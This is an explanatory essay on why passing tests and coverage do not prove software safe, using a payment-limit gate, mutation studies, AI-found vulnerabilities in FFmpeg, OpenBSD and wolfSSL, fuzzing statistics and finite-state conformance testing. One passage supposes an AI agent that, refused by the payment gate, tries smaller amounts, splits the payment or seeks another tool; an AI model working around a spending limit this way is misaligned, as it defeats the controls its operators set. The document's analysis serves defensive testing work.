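The short proof that the gate is safe does not cover the flawed version either. It was about whole numbers of any size, and it relied on the total being equal to the sum of the allowed payments, which is no longer true when the sum wraps. A proof about the 32-bit code would fail at this step, provided that it models integers the way the machine treats them.

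### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Coverage could still be a rough guide if suites with higher coverage generally found more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, among them a compiler and a database. They drew at random from the developers' tests to assemble 31,000 suites in fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on. A tool generated nearly 148,000 mutants, which are copies of the programs with small faults introduced, and the researchers recorded which ones each suite detected.

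Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between a test suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed always fell when they compared only suites with the same number of tests. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when there is no agreement. Across suites of different sizes, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, but a suite with more tests runs more code and also kills more mutants, so size alone could produce this pattern. When they compared suites of the same size, τ for Joda Time, a date library, fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.

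The study also measured how thoroughly suites tested the code they reached, by dividing the number of mutants killed by the number of mutants in the lines the suite ran. For the database, suites with higher coverage scored slightly lower. These suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but checked little of it.

The study ranked the test suites nearly identically whether it used statement coverage, branch coverage or a stricter relative of MC/DC that demands all 2ⁿ combinations of n conditions. The data give little support to Inozemtseva and Holmes's suggestion that the aviation rule on MC/DC may therefore add expense without necessarily adding quality. Even the developers' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% on the strictest measure, so no suite in the experiment satisfied it, and no one had designed the tests to meet it. Some earlier studies found that coverage helps only when it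 is close to 100%.

Researchers also disagree about the role of suite size. Gopinath and colleagues compared about 200 open-source projects and found that coverage correlated with mutation score, and that adding suite size to the model didn't improve it. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that size and coverage rise together, so such a model may be unable to separate their effects. Of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed, eight found some link between coverage and fault detection that did not depend on size. It seems safe to conclude that low coverage is a warning, since a suite cannot find a fault in code it never runs, but that high coverage is only weak evidence that a suite is effective.

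For security, the study's most important limitation is how it treated mutants that survived the developers' full test suite. There were tens of thousands of them, too many to check by hand, so the researchers assumed that all of them were equivalent to the original program and excluded them. In Apache POI, that removed 35% of the mutants. The study therefore counted only faults that the existing tests could find, and its results don't cover security holes that reach users because the full suite missed them.

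Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a method, called probabilistic coupling, that deals with particular faults instead of an average over many. It estimates the chance that a test suite will detect a given fault if it meets all of a set of goals, such as lines to run or mutants to kill. By this measure, "run the addition" is a very poor goal for finding the flawed gate's fault. Even in the most favourable state, only one in 2.1 million random amounts that meet the goal exposes the fault.

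### A line that ran five million times

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a very similar case in real software, a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, found it in early 2026.

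Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the fault in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices with a 32-bit counter, but records which slice owns each small block of the picture in a table with 16-bit entries. The highest number an entry can hold is 65,535, which the programmers also used to mark blocks that no slice owns.

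Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice number ever matches the marker. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last one is number 65,535, the same value as the marker. When the decoder processes that slice and checks a neighbouring position that doesn't exist, it mistakes the marker for the current slice's number and writes outside the memory it should be using, which crashes the program. Carlini's team think it would be hard to turn this into anything worse than a crash.

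Much of FFmpeg's testing consists of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Five million runs of one line did not test what happens at slice number 65,535 unless one of them involved that number. As with the payment gate, the dangerous value arises only after a long sequence of earlier steps, here 65,535 earlier slices in the same frame. The confusion of the two numbers dates from 2003, and a restructuring of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

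The same model found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The fault, which involves integers that wrap around, also shows how tests can cover every branch and still miss a crash. When two machines exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and the sender's kernel keeps a list of the gaps between them. If an acknowledgement fills a gap, the kernel deletes that gap from the list. If it reveals a new gap at the end, the kernel appends one. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only gap and also appends another, the kernel writes to an invalid address and crashes.

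This combination requires the acknowledged range to start both below the gap and above every byte acknowledged so far, which looked impossible. But the kernel compares positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, so according to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker can make both comparisons give the wrong result by claiming a starting point about 2³¹ away from the real data. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way.

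Normal traffic triggers the deletion and the appending in separate acknowledgements, so a test suite could cover both branches without ever taking both in one pass. Covering every path through the code, meaning every sequence of branches, would close this gap. But 20 independent yes-or-no decisions give more than a million paths, and a loop can make the number unlimited.

### Faults that do not crash

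Fuzzers eventually find many faults like those in FFmpeg and OpenBSD because a crash is easy to recognise. A flawed payment gate that approves two billion keeps running, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the fault.

Faults of this kind are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, which programmers call invariants. For the payment gate, the invariant is the payment cap. The study, published in December 2026, compared four ways of using a language model to find such bugs:

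- Agentic code review, in which the model reads the source code, forms a suspicion and tries it out.
- Informal correctness proofs, in which the model argues in ordinary reasoning that the code is right and looks for the place where the argument fails.
- Fuzzing with the model's help.
- Symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to calculate which values would lead the program down a given path.

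Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a study of 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from SQLite, a widely used database, and the rest from three libraries that compress data or read images. For each bug, the model received the source code from before the repair and had three runs, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the old and repaired versions. The model had to work out the invariant from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials.

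| Method (with Claude Mythos 5) | Found blind, of 21 | Found with the invariant supplied, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two.

The better methods missed bugs in the blind trials mostly because the model didn't know the rule the code was supposed to follow. Once it had the invariant, informal proofs succeeded on all 21 bugs, up from 8. But the informed trials overstate how well these methods would work in practice, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. A tester with a complete specification might have hundreds of rules and no hint about which one the code breaks. The scoring also used the repaired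 code as a test oracle, which testers don't have for bugs they haven't found yet.

Some of the models' successes in blind code review may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. The nine bugs that no model recognised therefore give the best evidence of whether models can find bugs they don't remember. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Claude Opus 4.5 found one, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found five. This ability is real and has grown quickly, but even the strongest of these three models missed four of the nine.

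The methods also found new bugs in software that controls what code may run. Code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that chips use to make sure they run only approved firmware. The flaw could have let a chip run unverified firmware. Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program is safe to run inside the kernel.

Fuzzing did badly here partly because it had no crash to look for, so adding a failure it can detect might help. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system in which a language model infers the invariants and writes them into the source code as assertions, which raise an alarm when a condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that bring the program closer to violating an assertion. On two benchmarks of known vulnerabilities, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI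 agents for the same task. The benchmarks contain different bugs from Anthropic's, so the two results do not contradict each other. In the payment gate, the assertion would add up the allowed payments in a 64-bit number and raise the alarm if the total exceeded 1,000. It would catch the wrapped payment as soon as an input triggered it, but the fuzzer would still have to find the right combination of total and amount.

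### Checks that nobody wrote

Every code-based coverage criterion applies only to code that exists. If a programmer forgets a check, there is no line or branch to cover and nothing for a mutation tool to change. Testers call a missing check like this a fault of omission.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* gives an example from a demonstration customer-support agent for a bank that had to verify authorisation before giving access to sensitive records. The agent had a deterministic, server-side gate for deposit accounts, which had passed its tests and automatically covered new VIP deposit accounts. But the ASSERT test cases exposed a gap: the developers had later added services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records that never called the gate.

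The loan service could have complete test coverage and still lack the check. Suppose it consists of two statements, one that fetches a record and one that returns it. A single test runs both, and since the code contains no decision, there is no branch left to cover. The deposit gate worked correctly wherever it ran, so its tests were right. Mutation testing would show that those tests are good, but it would not reveal the loan service's missing check.

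Listing the cases from the requirement does reveal the gap. There are four kinds of record, each of which can be read or changed, and tests of the deposit gate cover two of these eight cases. ASSERT took this approach, using conversations that covered all four kinds of record and a trace of the agent's actions that showed whether authorisation came before access to the data. The agent's final answer alone would not have been enough, because the order matters.

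The company then compared three versions of the agent on the same cases:

| Version | Forbidden actions that got through | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 0% |
| Prompt with added warnings | 6% | 0% |
| Policy rule outside the model | 0% | 0% |

Microsoft ran only two sets of 72 cases. If the percentages refer to all the cases in a set, they represent about six, four and zero cases, so the stronger prompt's advantage is a difference of two conversations. The cases were synthetic, and Microsoft presents them to illustrate the method, not to estimate how often such failures occur in practice.

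The better argument for the policy rule is how it works. The rule runs at a common point that the agent's tool calls pass through and checks the record's risk tier, whichever service the record came from, so it does not depend on each service calling a gate. This meets Anderson's condition that the system must always invoke the monitor, and it is why the rule covered services that its author had not considered individually.

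The published rule can still have gaps. For reading, it applies only to tools on a list, so it misses any new tool that nobody adds. It also treats a record without a risk tier as "standard" and lets it through. A future service that omits this field would therefore recreate the original fault, and the 72 cases would still pass because none of them would involve the new service.

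## How many passed tests support a numerical claim of safety?

In Microsoft's comparison, the policy rule let no forbidden action through in 72 cases. Even if all 72 had been attempts at something forbidden, a rule that fails on average once in 25 attempts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking them all. Statisticians can calculate how many passes are needed to support a given failure rate, provided that the test inputs resemble those the software will meet in use.

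### Three divided by *p*

Suppose a gate decides wrongly on a randomly drawn request with probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below *p* needs enough tests that a gate as bad as *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

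The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* tests, all passed.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests needed, all passed | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | under a second |
| below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| below 1 in a million | about 3 million | 50 minutes |
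| below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 35 days |

The payment gate keeps a running total, so each test counted there must be a whole session, started afresh. The program must also stay the same throughout testing. If a test fails and an engineer repairs the gate, the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced a fault worse than the one it removed.

A program's failure probability describes the program together with a source of inputs. Software doesn't wear out, and it either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the randomness in its failures comes from the program's surroundings, which feed it one input after another.

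### A billion hours

Engineers often state safety requirements as a failure rate per hour. The best-known limit, from civil aviation guidance, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

The same reasoning applies with hours in place of tests. A system that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour runs for *t* hours without failure with probability e^(−*t*/10⁹), which drops to 5% when *t* is about three billion hours. One copy would take about 340,000 years to run that long, and a thousand copies running side by side would take about 340 years.

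Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

One way to try to avoid impractically long tests is to extrapolate from the debugging record. As engineers remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to the fall. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the curve to the required level and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. Waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years, so this method also requires an impractical amount of testing.

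Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions run on a million inputs had far more joint failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A company that runs two separately written gates should expect some benefit, but it can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

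*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument, based on the diminishing returns from debugging. In one command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and by the 130th failure it was 70 times. Debugging removes the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. The paper argues that even if engineers built an ultra-dependable system, nobody would know it was one until it had been in use for a very long time.

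Numerical claims may still be feasible for some programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli grant that the arithmetic changes for a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. They set such systems aside because flight controls don't fit that description, but a payment gate does. Suppose an agent runs one session an hour, with 60 requests in each. A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then takes three billion sessions, or 180 billion requests, which a computer can check in 50 hours at a million requests per second.

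So for a small, fast gate, the number of tests is no longer the obstacle. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubt now centred on the test harness and oracle. If the payment gate's oracle adds up the allowed payments in 32-bit numbers, its sum wraps around just as the flawed gate's does, and it will approve all 180 billion decisions.

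### Letting earlier evidence count

The 3/*p* rule does not use what the tester knew before testing. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which states how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the test results. This should make a safety claim easier to support for a program that experts designed and reviewed with care.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much. Take first an observer with no prior knowledge, for whom every failure rate is equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of lasting another *t* hours at

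*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have a 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it must first complete a billion hours of failure-free testing.

An observer with real prior beliefs can reach a stronger claim, but most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must already believe to give a program an even chance of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, which added only 4.2 percentage points. They considered that prior belief unreasonable.

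If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even a perfect record over ten projects therefore leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure on the next, and this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

The 2011 article suggests a more useful prior, the probability that a program has no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini call its "probability of perfection". Careful reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they are evidence of perfection rather than direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. If an observer is 90% sure that a gate is perfect, its chance of surviving the next million hours is at least 90%, compared with 0.1% for the observer with no prior knowledge after the same 1,000-hour test.

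But someone has to justify the 90%. The natural evidence would be a record of how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting one. The Bayesian approach lets the observer combine tests with other evidence, and requires them to state how much each contributed to the final figure.

### What a fuzzer has seen only once

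A fuzzing campaign that finds no crash also leaves an unknown amount of risk. To estimate it, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. Biologists sampling insects in a rain forest estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't seen. Böhme treats each generated input as an insect and the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the insect's species.

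Suppose a fuzzer sends 10,000 files to a program that reads invoices:

| Behaviour | Files |
|---|---|
| Reads the invoice normally | 6,200 |
| Rejects a missing date | 2,900 |
| Rejects an unknown currency | 880 |
| Rejects an amount that is too long | 17 |
| Finds two invoices in one file | 2 |
| Repairs a damaged header | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs, which here gives 1/10,000. If one of the 10,000 files is set aside at random, the chance that none of the other 9,999 showed its behaviour is exactly 1 in 10,000, because only the file with the damaged header behaved in a way no other file did. The next new file is in nearly the same position, so its chance of showing a new behaviour should be about 1 in 10,000. If each crash counts as its own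 behaviour and none has occurred, the chance that the next input causes a crash should be no higher than that.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image-decoding library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate had fallen to 8 × 10⁻⁷. At that point AFL needed about 15 minutes to find each new path.

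For crashes alone, the 3/*p* rule would give a bound about thirty times lower, 3 divided by 124.8 million, if AFL drew its inputs independently from one fixed source. But AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. This biases the Good-Turing estimate too, but Böhme checked the estimator over 8.2 months of computing time on six programs and found reasonably low bias. Unlike the 3/*p* rule, the estimate also measures how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to explore.

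Rushby objected to this kind of extrapolation in 1992. He argued that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical loads because a bridge responds smoothly to load, whereas software can behave correctly on one input and fail on its neighbour. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that modern estimators don't assume smoothness, and that typical programs don't resemble the contrived ones on which extrapolation fails. He adds that the guarantee covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and only faults that its checks recognise. The flawed payment gate falls outside the guarantee on both counts if the fuzzer draws amounts up to 1,000 and checks only for crashes. The fuzzer would reach each branch thousands of times and none exactly once, so the estimated risk would be zero.

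Reducing the risk further takes more and more computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs and found that exponentially more machines cover the same code exponentially faster but reach new code only linearly faster. If doubling the machines from one to two finds one more vulnerability within the same day, the next takes four machines and the one after that eight. Ten extra vulnerabilities take about a thousand machines. Finding known vulnerabilities again takes little computing power, so an attacker with the same fuzzer can quickly find those the defender has found but not yet repaired.

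### When somebody chooses the inputs

Each of these figures depends on both the program and the source of its inputs. If *D*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* arrives, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 otherwise, then the failure probability is the sum of *D*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) over all inputs. Testers estimate it by running the program on inputs drawn from *D*, which represents normal use.

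An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from *D*. If a failing input exists and the attacker knows it, the attacker sends it every time, and the failure probability is 1. If no failing input exists, the probability is 0. In either case, the failure probability that testers estimated under *D* no longer applies.

Suppose the company's real payments never exceed 100,000, so the flawed payment gate never receives an amount large enough to wrap its total. Three million sessions drawn from real use would all pass, and the claim that the gate fails in fewer than one session in a million would be true, but an attacker could still empty the account with two requests.

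A low failure rate delays attackers, because they must first find an input that fails, but the delay can be short. If one random request in a million gets past a gate, an agent that sends ten random requests per second has a 63% chance of getting one through within 28 hours. Anyone who has read the code will be faster.

An agent can invalidate the test statistics without any hostile intent. If the gate refuses a payment of 200, an agent trying to finish its task may try 150, then split the payment, then look for another tool. Its requests depend on earlier refusals and cluster near the limit, where ordinary requests are rare. When one works, the agent may well use it again. Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another, and that nobody knew how to convert between them. That warning applies to a gate that was tested on last year's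 human payments and now handles an agent's requests.

### Hoare's question

Most software works well enough without any such statistics. Hoare (1996), a founder of the field of program proof, asked why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Twenty years earlier, it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. Delivered code contained one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines. Only about ten of the several thousand deaths that an analysis had attributed to dependence on computers came from software errors.

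Part of his answer is good engineering practice. Managers insisted on design reviews, programmers added checks against each other's mistakes, and companies used failed tests to correct their methods as well as their code. Another part is that research on proofs had improved programming languages, for example by adding strict types, which let a compiler reject many errors before the program runs.

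Hoare compared software errors to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Because users run even general-purpose programs in "highly stereotyped ways", early testing and use find the vicious errors. A typical error reported after that would not be expected to recur for 5,000 years. If customers report a hundred such errors a year, Hoare estimated, the code must contain about half a million. Correcting each one as it was reported would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth, so he thought it better to leave them alone.

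That advice is sound as long as nobody searches for the errors that seldom cause failures. Users seldom trigger these errors because they use the software in familiar ways, and those who do trigger one often find a way around it. An attacker deliberately uses the software in unfamiliar ways and keeps any error they find to exploit.

People and machines now search for such errors on a large scale. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, all found by its models within about a year. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of them. One vulnerability, in the encryption library wolfSSL, resembles the payment gate's flaw. The library counted message length in a 32-bit number that wrapped around on messages over four gigabytes, which let an attacker forge the code that shows nobody has altered the message. Few ordinary users would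 authenticate a message that long. The list also includes flaws in runc, which starts containers, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. Engineers use both to build sandboxes.

The 5,087 reports may include false positives, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without review by outside security firms. Those firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), which covers the counts from May, relays a warning that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Of 27 flaws with public identifiers at that time, the model had rated eight as critical, and independent scoring or the maintainers upheld only one of those ratings. The dashboard also doesn't record how much code the models searched, so it gives no error rate to compare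 with Hoare's. It does show that thousands of faults remained after years of satisfactory use.

Hoare still advised researchers to apply proof to the parts of large systems where errors depend on timing and can "lurk untestable for many years", such as the code that keeps two processes from changing the same data at once. The payment gate would have an error of this kind if it overspent when requests arrived at the same time.

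## When does a finite set of tests amount to a proof?

A low failure rate does not protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs. A test suite matches a proof only if it rules out every failing input, either because it tries every possible input or because there is a good reason the untried ones can't fail.

### Trying every input

A computer that checks a billion inputs per second can try every value of one 32-bit number, about 4.3 billion of them, in 4.3 seconds. Two such numbers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take one computer 585 years and a thousand computers seven months. Testing every input to Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier has become feasible since 1970, because the same thousand computers would finish all 2⁵⁴ multiplications in five hours.

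The payment gate can be tested exhaustively, even though it has 10³⁰ possible sessions of ten requests, because its rule handles one request at a time and uses only the running total and the amount. The total is always between 0 and 1,000, and a 32-bit amount has 2³² possible values, so there are about 4.3 trillion cases, which take 72 minutes to test. In each case the test checks the decision and the new total.

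If every case passes, the short proof's reasoning extends the result to sessions of any length, because every request leaves a total that the tests also cover. These tests would expose the 32-bit flaw because they include a request for 2,147,483,000 when the total is already 1,000.

The argument holds only if the gate's answer depends solely on the total and the amount, which the tests can't establish. If the gate also used the date, passing every test today wouldn't prove that it would work correctly tomorrow. An engineer can establish that the gate uses no other information by reading the code, or by writing the rule in a language whose compiler stops a function from using anything but its arguments.

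### A gate with four states

A tester who can't see the code or set the total needs another approach. It applies to finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and respond to each input with an output and a move to a next state, both determined by the current state and the input. A payment gate with a limit of 3, which accepts requests for 1 or 2, is a machine with four states:

| Total | Request for 1 | Request for 2 |
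|---|---|---|
| 0 | allow, total becomes 1 | allow, total becomes 2 |
| 1 | allow, total becomes 2 | allow, total becomes 3 |
| 2 | allow, total becomes 3 | refuse, total stays 2 |
| 3 | refuse, total stays 3 | refuse, total stays 3 |

The tester can restart the gate, send requests and see the decisions, but can't see the total. Vaandrager and Melse (*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, 2024) credit Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, 1978) with independently finding a way to test such a machine completely. Engineers call it the W-method.

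The tester first needs a way to tell the states apart. Three requests for 1 are enough here, because the gate allows all three if the total starts at 0, two if it starts at 1, one if it starts at 2, and none if it starts at 3.

The tester also needs prefixes, opening sequences that between them reach every state and then try every request there. Nine are enough: the empty sequence; 1; 2; 1,1; 1,2; 2,1; 2,2; 1,2,1; and 1,2,2. The suite consists of each prefix followed by 1,1,1. Four of the resulting nine sessions are the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester runs only five:

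| Session | Expected decisions |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | allow, allow, allow, refuse, refuse |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | allow, allow, refuse, refuse, refuse |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | allow, refuse, allow, refuse, refuse |
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | allow, allow, refuse, refuse, refuse, refuse |
| 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | allow, allow, refuse, refuse, refuse, refuse |

Suppose an implementation with at most four states passes. It gives four different responses to 1,1,1 after the empty prefix, 1, 2, and 1,2, so those prefixes must lead to four different states. These are all the states it has, so its response to 1,1,1 identifies which one it was in. The last request of each of the eight non-empty prefixes tests a different entry in the gate's table. The tester sees the decision on that request, and the response to the 1,1,1 that follows shows which state the implementation moved to. Every entry is therefore right,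 and the implementation makes the right decisions in sessions of any length. These 27 requests amount to a proof, provided that the implementation has at most four states.

Testing every entry in the table would not be enough. The sessions (1,1,1,1), (2,2) and (1,2,2) together also use all eight entries. A gate that adds refused amounts to its total passes all three, because each decision is right and only the stored total is wrong. The session (2,2,1,1,1) exposes the error, because the gate wrongly refuses the first 1 after the refused 2. Chow likewise notes that branch coverage finds every wrong output in such a machine but can miss a move to the wrong state.

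Showing that an implementation meets a single requirement may take fewer tests than showing that it matches the full model. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) describes a three-state machine for which four tests establish that an implementation meets one requirement, while a fifth reveals that it still differs from the full model.

The method also relies on comparing outputs exactly. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that if the oracle accepts responses that are only similar to the expected ones, the suite can miss faults unless the identifying sequences separate the states clearly enough for the looser comparison.

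### Extra states and hidden counters

If the implementation may have *k* more states than the specification, the tester must also insert every sequence of up to *k* requests between each prefix and the 1,1,1. For the small gate, this comes to 5 × 2ᵏ sessions, leaving out any session that is just the beginning of a longer one.

| Extra states allowed | Sessions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 5,120 |
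| 20 | 5.2 million |
| 40 | 5.5 trillion |

The number doubles with each extra state because there are two possible requests. The full payment gate has 1,001 states and, if amounts run from 1 to 1,000, a thousand possible requests. With no extra states, the method needs a million sessions of 1,002 requests each. A computer running a million requests per second would finish them in 17 minutes. Testing would take 12 days with one extra state and 32 years with two.

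Extra states are easy to introduce. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. An 8-bit counter could turn the small gate's four states into 1,024. Testing for the 1,020 extra states would take a number of sessions 308 digits long.

Suppose the small gate contains a counter that makes it allow every request from the hundredth in a session onward. It passes all five sessions, because the longest has only six requests. To reach the hundredth request with the W-method, the tester would have to allow for 94 extra states and run about 10²⁹ sessions. One session of a hundred requests would also find the fault, but the tester would have to guess that the counter runs to a hundred and not to a million.

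Any finite test suite has a longest test, and a program can behave correctly up to that length and fail afterward. Peleska (2008), in *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing*, calls this the time-bomb problem and concludes that testing cannot establish equivalence for a true black box. A computer's finite memory limits the number of states, but Peleska notes that this limit is far too large to help. Chow relied on human judgement to bound the number of states, and excluded designs in which counters or control variables influence the order of operations. The full payment gate fits his method only if each possible total counts as a separate state.

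The W-method covers more than its formula suggests. Vaandrager and Melse proved that a suite built for *k* extra states also catches every faulty machine, however many states it has, in which each state can be reached within *k* requests from a state reached by the prefixes for the specification's own states. For a model of the FreeBSD operating system's network code with 55 states and 13 inputs, a suite built for two extra states catches some faulty machines with as many as 9,309 states. This helps with faults a few requests away from normal behaviour, but a counter reaches its dangerous value only after many requests.

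The method can also be useful when the assumption fails. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues on an airbag controller and a train speed monitor, in which these suites found significantly more faults than random testing, even in programs outside the assumed limits. For such programs, passing the suite is good evidence of correctness but not a proof.

### Inputs that behave alike

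Equivalence classes reduce the number of inputs instead of counting states, but they assume that the program treats every member of a class alike. In the 1990s, the French computer scientist Marie-Claude Gaudel and her colleagues made such assumptions explicit. They started from the exhaustive test set, which contains every instance of every rule in the specification and is usually infinite. To reduce it to a finite set, the tester adds hypotheses. Under a uniformity hypothesis, a program that is right on one value in a class is right on all of them. Under a regularity hypothesis, a program that is right on all inputs up to some size is right on larger ones. If the hypotheses hold, passing the finite set is equivalent to passing the exhaustive one. The flawed payment gate breaks the uniformity hypothesis for amounts over 1,000, and the gate with a hidden counter breaks the regularity hypothesis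 for sessions.

Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, replace the bare hypothesis with a theorem. They consider machines that choose their next step by conditions on the current input, such as "the number is even", and calculate outputs with formulas. The tester must know a finite list of the conditions and formulas that the implementation might use, and a limit on its number of states. Two rules then determine which inputs to test:

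- For every two conditions that can hold at the same time, include an input that satisfies both.
- If two formulas can give different results on such an overlap, include an input from it on which they differ.

The example has six conditions and five formulas over all whole numbers, and the four inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14 satisfy both rules. In one state, a faulty version checks whether the number is positive instead of whether it is even. The input sequence 7, 14 exposes this fault because the last output is 15, but the specification requires 14.

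To prove the theorem, we start with a sequence of inputs that makes the two machines differ. We replace each input with the chosen input from the same overlap of conditions, which is one that separates the two formulas if any input in that overlap can. Both machines follow the same steps as before and still give different outputs. So any difference on the infinitely many inputs also appears on the four, and a complete suite for finite-state machines over those four inputs will find it.

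Whether the theorem applies to the payment gate depends on the list of conditions. A correct gate refuses every amount over 1,000, so a tester might treat all those amounts as one condition and test only 1,001. The flawed gate refuses 1,001 at every total, but it allows 2,147,483,000 once 1,000 has been spent. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't cover this gate, because the gate's sums wrap around and the list has no condition for that.

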